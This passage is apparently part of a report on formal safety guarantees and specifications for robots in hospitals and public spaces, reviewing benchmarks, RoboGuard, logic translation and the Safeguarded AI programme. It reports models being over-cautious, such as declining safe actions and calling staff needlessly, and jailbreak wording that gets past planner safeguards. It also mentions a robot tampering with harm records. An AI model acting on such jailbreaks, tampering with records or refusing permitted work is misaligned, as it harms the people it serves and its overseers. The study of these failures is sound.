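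The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, which means roughly that the new encounter could have come anywhere in the sequence of past ones. This condition fails if the hospital collected its data by day and the robot now works in dim light at night, or if the hospital moves the robot to a children's ward. The robot can keep using its margin of 0.18 metres, but the 99% figure no longer has any basis, and the calculation doesn't reveal the change. The hospital therefore has to record the conditions under which it collected the data, have the robot slow down outside them, and repeat the measurements after a change.

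### Unidentified objects and hidden people

Some rules can be applied without recognizing objects. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) notes that deciding which object to approach may require understanding images and language, while distance sensors are enough to decide whether moving forward would cause a collision. Its design, FEARL, uses a large module to condense the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers. A separate module combines these numbers with sensor readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. This separation makes formal verification feasible, because current tools can't verify a large vision and language model together with the controller.

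A robot that keeps away from everything its scanner detects also protects objects no engineer thought of. But a scanner that sweeps a single plane at ankle height does not detect an overhanging tabletop, so the robot could still hit it.

Treating an unidentified object as a protected object restricts the robot's movement fairly little, but treating it as a possible person restricts it more, because a person may start walking. The robot in the earlier example may accelerate towards a parcel more than 0.41 metres away, but towards a person only if the distance exceeds 1.45 metres. The robot can't tell which distance applies from the object's stillness, since a person asleep on a bench is also still.

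The same calculation gives a speed limit for places where the view is blocked. At a corner, the robot can assume that someone is about to step out at 1.6 metres per second. The table shows the highest steady speed that passive safety allows under that assumption, using the same braking and reaction times as before.

| Distance to the unidentified object or the edge of the view (m) | Highest steady speed (m/s) |
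|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 |

A monitor can check this rule if the robot logs how far it could see. But in a corridor lined with trolleys half a metre away on each side, the rule limits a robot that treats every trolley as a possible person to 0.34 metres per second. A hospital will want the robot to recognise trolleys so that it can move faster, but if its detector misclassifies a wheelchair user as a trolley, the rule will no longer protect that person.

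### Whose parcel, whose cup

No sensor can measure who owns a parcel, so the robot needs other evidence, such as a label, an entry in a property register or the word of the person standing beside it. The ownership predicate should therefore have a third value, "unknown", which the specification treats as "belongs to someone else".

Whether a cup is rubbish is a matter of judgement. Suppose a model judges correctly 95% of the time, and the robot finds 200 cups a day, of which 20 are still in use. On average it leaves nine cups of rubbish behind and throws away one that somebody wanted. In an office this may be acceptable. In a hospital, the cup could contain a patient's sample. The hospital can avoid the judgement with a rule such as

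G (discard → on return tray),

which lets the robot throw away only cups that someone has put on a particular tray. People then have to know what the tray means, but the robot only has to establish where the cup is.

Agreement to be touched is harder to recognise. A patient who holds out an arm may be offering it, pointing at something or keeping the robot away. The robot can ask, but then it has to determine who answered, whether they understood, and whether they have since changed their mind. Wrongly concluding that the patient agreed is the dangerous error, so the robot should treat silence and unclear answers as refusals. For patients who cannot speak, the hospital needs another procedure, in which a nurse records the agreement.

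### How well models make such judgements

Large models that process images and text can use context that geometric rules ignore. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table. This is appropriate for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

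Their benchmark, ASIMOV, is the first of a series from Google DeepMind. For one part, a model was given ordinary pictures of homes and offices and suggested a dangerous addition to each, such as a small child beside the robot. A second model added it to the picture, and the first then wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences. Another part came from hospital injury reports. People voted on whether instructions were desirable, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those votes. The benchmark contains 2.9 million instructions, but only 1,140 have human labels.

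Sermanet and colleagues also had models write "constitutions", lists of rules in plain language that a model receives before it judges an instruction. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than when it had hand-written rules or no rules. The researchers do not recommend a universal constitution, because rules have to suit the local law, culture and administration.

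*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to video and to the limits of a particular robot body. The three leading models named the likely injury correctly in over 90% of written scenarios, but two of them were 27% and 40% less accurate on videos. In another test, models had to point to objects in a picture that respected a stated limit, such as the maximum weight the robot could lift. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Training one robotics model on 200 examples gave it a lower violation rate than any of the others, so some of the weakness came from a lack of training on such examples. None of the three parts of this benchmark tests whether a model can recognise ownership or consent.

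The more recent *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 with a sequence of pictures. In each task, the model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. An answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the danger and proposes a workable next step.

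The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was fully correct on 56.1% of the single pictures and 61.5% of the sequences. The table gives results for the sequences. Cui and colleagues made EmbodiSafety-4B by training the small model Qwen3.5-4B on safety examples.

| Model | Fully correct (%) | Went ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called someone (%) | Did not simply go ahead when it safely could have (%) |
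|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5 | 3.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 7.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1 | 23.2 | 47.4 |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 27.4 | 0.0 | 71.9 |

The leading models usually act cautiously when they should, but they are often cautious when they don't need to be. Claude Opus 5.5 also called a person in 22.2% of the cases where the robot could have recovered alone. A hospital might accept this from a robot that makes few decisions, but staff who receive many needless requests may start approving them without checking.

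The scores are somewhat uncertain because a video generator made the pictures and another AI model graded the explanations and proposed actions. Three other experts relabelled a sample of the tasks, and their majority choice matched the official response for 94.0% of single pictures and 91.7% of sequences. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be cases where careful people disagree.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model released with the benchmark can halt a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resume once the area is clear. It also reports a test of how precisely the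 model can time events in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The average error was 0.96 seconds, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels almost a metre in that time. A model like this can help decide whether the cup is rubbish, but the distance rule should rely on faster sensors and a simpler program.

### A language model that writes the rule for a room

A model can turn a general rule into a formula for the room the robot is in. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which does this for robots whose plans come from a large language model.

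The designer gives RoboGuard a description of what the robot can do and a few rules in English. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot moves around, it builds a map that lists regions, the objects in them and the routes between them. A second language model, which receives no messages from the user, goes through the rules one at a time and writes a temporal logic formula for each. If the map shows a chemical spill in region 7, for example, the model might write

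G ¬goto(region 7).

RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and", then converts the result into an automaton that checks the proposed plan step by step. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the safety formula. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the formula, whatever the first language model proposed.

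The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with someone, in simulated offices and outdoor areas. The most effective method of wording requests to get past the planner's own safeguards produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could inspect its internal state. The robot still completed every safe task, though these were simple ones, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

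The second stage provably enforces the formula, so the remaining failures occurred when the language model wrote the wrong one. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, the rate of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model no longer reasoned step by step before writing the formula.

RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one test with the real robot, the map contained no people at first, so there was no rule about approaching them. RoboGuard added that rule after the robot found somebody. If the detector misses a person, RoboGuard won't add a rule for them. The formulas refer to actions such as going to a region, not to distances or braking, so a hospital would still need a separate filter to keep the robot a metre away from patients.

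### Correct grammar, wrong meaning

Language models now usually get the grammar of formal languages right, but they get the meaning right less reliably. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and asked it to translate English instructions into temporal logic. It got 48% of the formulas wrong. A smaller model, which two of the same researchers had earlier helped train for a different formal language, got about 15% wrong.

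Asking a model to translate the same instruction several times is only a partial check. When GPT-5.2 translated an instruction the same way every time, the formula was still wrong in 37.5% of cases. Some errors come from the instructions themselves, because 114 in the test collection appear with two or more conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can be right every time.

Wang and colleagues therefore let the system decline to answer. One model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system combines that comparison with the consistency of repeated translations into a single score, and accepts the formula only if the score meets a threshold. Conformal methods set the threshold so that, on average, the system accepts a wrong formula for at most a chosen share of *all* instructions.

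With that share set at 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the instructions in signal temporal logic. If the system reaches the 10% limit, 10 of every 34.7 formulas it accepts are wrong, or about 29%. A hospital deciding how far to trust an accepted formula needs this higher figure, because the 10% limit makes the system sound safer than it is.

The guarantee weakens when the instructions change, just as it does for distance measurements. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold using the most complex instructions and applied it to moderately complex ones, 15.1% of instructions led to an accepted wrong formula. The rate was already 13.7% on the most complex instructions in this test, so the change in instructions explains only part of the excess. A filter meant to reject unfamiliar instructions did not reduce the 15.1% rate, because the moderately complex instructions looked familiar.

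*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead involves the user in building a formula one symbol at a time. When the first language model's output leaves the next symbol uncertain, the system consults a second model, and if several options remain, the user chooses. In tests, the system had a 99% success rate and asked the user for help in 0.378% of cases. Adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

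Even a formula that researchers present as correct can miss something. Sundarsingh and colleagues translate "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" as

F (picked up red box ∧ F (in storage ∧ put down)),

where *put down* means that the robot has put down whatever it is carrying. A robot could pick up the red box, leave it in the corridor, fetch a blue box and put that in storage. It would satisfy the formula. A reader who knows what the instruction means can easily overlook this, because no sensible person would do it.

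### Checking a rule that a model wrote

A program can check whether such a formula is well formed, whether any behaviour satisfies it, and whether a given plan does. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that writing a correct specification is error-prone. No program can compare the formula with what the hospital meant, because that exists only in people's heads and in ambiguous English sentences.

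People can still look for mismatches, and programs can make that easier. Given two candidate formulas, a program can produce a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two versions of the rule about the epoxy floor, it might show a robot that spends an hour on the floor and then leaves. A nurse who has never studied logic can say whether that is allowed. This method misses any mistake that all the candidates share.

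A hospital can also limit what the model may change. Suppose engineers write and verify a fixed formula for distance and speed, and the robot has to obey

fixed ∧ generated.

Every trace that satisfies the combination also satisfies the fixed part, so a bad generated formula cannot loosen the distance rule. It can still add a harmful restriction, such as forbidding the robot to leave a fire exit it is blocking. If it contradicts the fixed part, no plan satisfies both, and the robot needs a fallback action.

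The hospital can only estimate how often the generated part has the wrong meaning. If reviewers check 300 formulas from a random sample of rooms and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A robot that writes 500 formulas a day because its map keeps changing could still get up to five wrong each day. The estimate applies only to the same model, the same English rules and similar rooms.

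An auditor investigating an incident therefore needs a log of the robot's movements and of each generated formula. For each formula, the log must also include when it took effect, the map and English rules used to generate it, and the version of the model that produced it. With these, the auditor can tell whether the robot violated its formula, the map omitted the visitor, or the model mistranslated the rule.

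## Effects and conditions the specification leaves out

Suppose the hospital robot's map is complete, its detector never misses anyone, and every formula means what the hospital intended. The robot can still hurt someone without breaking a rule, because the rules cover only what the state and the world model describe.

### When every check passes

On a rainy morning, the robot fetches supplies from another building and leaves a wet track down the corridor. Ten minutes later, a visitor slips on it. By then the robot is two floors away, so it satisfies every rule about distance, speed and contact. A monitor that checks the proof's assumptions raises no alarm, because the robot moved exactly as the model predicted. An impact measure based on the same variables also misses the water. None of these tools can help until someone thinks to add a variable for water on the floor.

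Harm can also come from another person's reaction. Suppose a sidewalk robot approaches the curb at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.56 metres to stop, so at 0.6 metres from the curb it can still stop in time. An approaching driver doesn't know that. At its current speed the robot would be in the road in 0.4 seconds, so the driver swerves and hits a cyclist, even though the robot never leaves the pavement. Instead of modelling what makes drivers swerve, its engineers could more simply require the robot to stay at least two seconds from the curb at its current speed. It could then move at no more than 0.3 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away.

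Small effects that a rule permits can add up. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, a robot 0.6 metres wide that keeps to the wall leaves 1.8 metres clear, well above a required minimum of 1.2. Two beds, each a metre wide, need 2.0 metres to pass each other. With one robot in the corridor, they can pass before or after it. With fifty robots, one every 1.2 metres, they have nowhere to pass for 60 metres, although every robot obeys its rule. Similarly, if each robot contributes 45 decibels of noise at a patient's bed, fifty contribute 62, because n equal sources add 10 · log₁₀ n decibels. The Spanish power plants that disconnected one after another were a similar case. The remedy is a rule about the total, such as "no more than five robots in this corridor", and a monitor that receives every robot's position.

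Conditions can also change after the proof. Suppose waxing the floor cuts the robot's braking rate from 2 to 1 metre per second squared. Under the rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved for static safety, a robot moving at 1 metre per second may accelerate towards a parcel just over 0.41 metres away. On the waxed floor it then hits the parcel at nearly 0.8 metres per second. A monitor can detect the weak braking only once the robot brakes, so the hospital should have the robot test its brakes in an empty area after each waxing.

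People's behaviour changes as well. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that drivers who get used to automated cars may become more aggressive around them. A safety record from a million miles of earlier driving may then no longer apply.

### What an action leaves alone and what follows from it

Researchers met the problem of unlisted effects long before hospitals had robots. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that could infer in a formal language that a strategy would achieve its goal. They described the world as a series of situations, with each action leading to the next. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that looking up a number does not make the caller lose the telephone.

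The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. With n actions and m facts that can change, a program may need n × m such statements. A hospital robot with 20 actions and 500 facts may need 10,000.

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a standard remedy in 1991. For each fact F, the engineer lists everything that can make it true or false. With F′ for the same fact after the action,

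F′ ↔ (the action makes F true) ∨ (F ∧ ¬(the action makes F false)).

This takes one statement for each fact, or 500 for the robot. But it works only if the lists are complete, because the formula implies that nothing else changes F. If nobody has listed "driving with wet wheels" as a cause of wet floors, the model implies that the floor stays dry, and a proof can rely on that false conclusion.

The *ramification problem*, which takes its name from a 1987 Stanford thesis by Finger, concerns what follows from an action indirectly. The listed effect of pushing the parcel is that it is now at place 5. If place 5 is in front of a fire door, the push also blocks the door, and if there is a vent in the floor, it blocks the vent. An engineer who attached all such consequences to the action "push" would have to revise the list whenever someone moved the furniture. A general constraint is more economical:

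at(x, 5) → blocked(fire door).

The constraint covers parcels, beds and parked robots alike, but it doesn't determine on its own what changes. If the program also assumes that a clear door stays clear unless something blocks it, it can restore consistency by inferring either that the door is now blocked or that the parcel never moved. The engineer has to add that objects block doors and that clear doors do not hold objects in place.

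In the water district, engineers can work out most of the unlisted effects from the equations for flow in pipes. An engineer who enters a new valve position can calculate the pressure at hundreds of taps without having listed those pressures as effects. Nobody has comparable equations for predicting how drivers react when a robot rolls towards the curb.

### The dispute over guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scheme with a world model, a specification and a verifier, in which the world model must include all potential future effects relevant to the specification. People disagree about whether anyone can meet that requirement outside a factory or a laboratory, and the disagreement depends on four premises.

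**Models can over-approximate effects.** A model *over-approximates* if it allows everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, it might include every path a visitor could take at walking pace. This accounts for unpredictable people, but only in the variables the model already has. Adding more paths won't account for a wet floor if the model has no variable for it. An over-approximation can also be too wide to be useful. If the model allows any driver to swerve at any moment, it can't be used to show that a robot near a road is harmless. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires over-approximation only where it is feasible.

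**Narrow uses need only narrow models.** Dalrymple and colleagues argue that how detailed a model must be depends on the specification and on where the system operates. Their examples of manageable targets include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader points out in reply that the proposal addresses a narrower question, whether a machine can make particular dangerous products.

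The reply is right about the synthesiser example, but Dickson also quotes a broader aim from the same paper, which is to keep the risk of harmful applications below a set bound. Checking sequences against a list of pathogens does not achieve that aim. A hospital can use a floor plan and a model of its robot's movement to prove that the robot never enters the operating theatre, but proving that it causes no falls requires a model of floors, shoes and patients.

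Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, which challenges the assumption that physical models can be accurate enough. Engineers had formally verified properties of the Perseverance rover's software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, removing every software fault would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. A prover also needs data about the starting state, and the amount can be very large. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

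Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. They add that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

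Making assumptions explicit is a good reason to prefer a model to an unexamined belief, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. Uncertainty is hard to estimate for a hazard the model doesn't contain, because nobody has counted how often that hazard occurs. The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest, because a plan can succeed with good predictions about one route and corrections along the way, whereas a proof has to cover every relevant effect of every permitted command. For example, a robot can reach the ward reliably without any model of wet floors. Dickson's conclusion that we can at best have guarantees about rough approximations over short periods fits the proofs for ground robots well. Those proofs are still useful, because the approximation includes braking distance. Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that he quite likes formal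 verification but that many papers substantially over-claim.

**The specification can be good enough.** Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of a concept like "harm" can be complete. Let O be the true answer to whether an event is harmful, and I the machine's specification. The entropy H(O) is the amount of information, in bits, needed to settle the question, and I(O; I) is how much of it the specification supplies. Young's claim is that, for any ambiguous or context-dependent concept,

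I(O; I) < H(O).

If half of all events are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. For a specification that misclassifies a tenth of harmful events and a tenth of harmless ones, I(O; I) is 0.53 bits. Young proposes measuring a specification's quality by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), which is 0.53 in this case.

Young attributes the inequality to the *data processing inequality*, by which processing data cannot add information about its source, and to the fact that the concept is external to the machine. General information theory gives only "less than or equal to", so the strict inequality depends on assuming that the specification does not settle every case. This assumption is plausible for harm but not for "the pressure at the clinic is at least 2.0 bar".

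The ratio also treats both kinds of error alike. A specification that forbids every harmful event and 40% of the harmless ones scores only 0.40, but it permits no harmful events. The one that scores 0.53 permits a tenth of them. Dalrymple and colleagues use this difference when they suggest conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Such a specification can be incomplete and still protect people if its writers know which way it errs, but in the wet-floor case the writers didn't know there was anything to forbid.

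Young recommends adding physical limits on speed, force and reach that, like a circuit breaker, work regardless of what the software does. A 300-kilogram robot has 600 joules of kinetic energy at 2.0 metres per second but only 13.5 joules at 0.3 metres per second, so a mechanical speed limiter makes many unforeseen collisions less serious. The limiter doesn't stop the robot from wetting the floor or blocking a fire door. The proposal is still a conceptual framework and has not been tested on a robot.

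### A bound on harm across many models

Engineers who don't trust any single world model can check an action against many. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The most pessimistic expert's estimate of the risk is then at least as high as the correct one. The method ignores experts whose theories fit the evidence badly.

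Each candidate model, or theory τ, starts with a *prior* probability P(τ). After the machine has gathered data D, Bayes' rule gives the theory a *posterior* probability P(τ | D), proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. The method sorts the theories by posterior, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and keeps theory n if

pₙ ≥ α(p₁ + … + pₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Let K be the set of theories it keeps and τ* the true theory. If α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action x,

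P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over τ in K of P(harm | x, τ, D).

A program can then refuse any action for which the right-hand side is above a chosen limit.

Suppose a robot is about to guide a patient down a corridor and has three theories about the floor, each with a prior of one third. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the patient falls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 0.70 | 0.1 |
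| The floor is damp | 0.25 | 2 |
| The floor has a film of disinfectant | 0.05 | 30 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 2.1% chance of a fall. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires a δ of 0.05 and an α below 0.017, so the method keeps all three theories and the bound is 30%. Raising α to 0.1 removes the disinfectant theory and lowers the bound to 2%, but the guarantee then holds with only about 70% probability. With a thousand equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00005, and the method would keep theories with very little support.

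Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for data that consist of independent samples from one fixed source. It uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, here again the disinfectant theory. The bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount. A robot's data are rarely independent samples from one fixed source, because its actions affect what it observes next.

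The researchers tested the bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. With α near 0, the program rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the method did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a program given the true theory caused many explosions when the accepted risk was 10% per action, since 25 such actions carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

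Both bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. They also assume exact posteriors, which usually require too much computation. Bengio and colleagues list approximation errors, excessive caution, and the search for the most pessimistic plausible theory as open problems.

If no candidate theory is right, the bound on real harm no longer follows. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior can instead settle on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the observations. These theories can still predict harm poorly. If none of the robot's theories includes water on the floor, each gives a zero chance that the robot's wet track will make someone slip. The maximum across them is then also zero, and adding more theories of the same kind doesn't change it. The researchers hope that partial theories, similar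 to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, could remove the need for one complete and correct model.

The method offers some protection when the record of harm is unreliable. Suppose one theory predicts when patients fall and another predicts when staff *record* a fall. As long as the records are accurate, the data cannot distinguish the two theories, and with a small enough α, the method very probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the robot can avoid ever tampering with them.

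### What closed-loop tests have measured

In a *closed-loop* test, the machine's actions change what it observes next, so errors can build up as they would in use. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of safety research on learned world models that draws on 163 works, finds that such evidence is uneven. Many studies show a fault in a model's predictions or in the resulting plan, but fewer follow the fault through the machine's actions and later updates to the model.

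A model that accurately predicts recorded data can still be a poor basis for control. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers altered a model used to balance a pole on a cart. Its predictions fitted the test data no worse than before, but the controller that relied on it performed substantially worse. A planner can make a model's errors more dangerous, because it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome and may find one whose actual outcome is worse than predicted.

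None of the evaluation methods that Wang and colleagues examined uses a single definition of a hazard to measure all of the following: whether the model represents the situation correctly, how it ranks possible actions, whether physical harm results, whether intervention is timely, and whether a bad update can be undone. Evidence about repeated updates is especially sparse because most studies test a single version. A hospital that installs new robot software every month therefore has little published evidence about whether last month's safety results still apply.

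Wang and colleagues recommend giving the learned model and an independent simulator or test site the same starting state and possible actions. If a parcel is in the corridor, for example, the robot might push it, wait or take another route. Comparing the results shows whether the model's errors change the robot's choice. The comparison can't reveal a safe action missing from the list. According to the review, a simulator may also share the model's omissions. If both leave out water, the simulations won't show a visitor slipping on it.

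Even without such an omission, tests without a failure prove little about rare events, as with the sample of generated formulas. A robot that completes 1,000 test journeys without a collision could still have about four collisions a week when it makes 200 journeys a day.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put the guaranteed-safety scheme into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), initially directed by David Dalrymple. Its original aims, from early 2024, were to show that advanced AI could control safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only with such checks in place.

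In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had dropped a planned competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive without the agency's help. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into software tools for modelling and proof, then made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications. Dalrymple preferred applications in software and information technology because feedback comes faster there, so the programme can make a difference sooner, and because people will need good tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own.

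Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. As of December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It has cancelled a planned second funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, but first-round projects, including one on supply chains for medicines, will run to completion.

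Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* runs to the end of 2027. Robots among people and the operation of water systems appear only in a list of possible applications. Because of this change of direction, the programme will probably produce little evidence about a robot in a corridor or a pump that serves a clinic. The change is not evidence that guarantees for such systems are impossible, since nobody tried to produce them and failed.

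The choice of cybersecurity also fits what formal verification has done best. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Those proofs covered the software's behaviour, which its code largely determines, but not the helicopter's physical effects on its surroundings, such as gravel blown by its downdraught.

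Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the new tools are meant to let many AI systems write and check them in parallel. Trust in a verified system will then depend more on its specification and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. The programme therefore also funds tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might prompt a hospital to check whether its robot ever goes outside in the rain.
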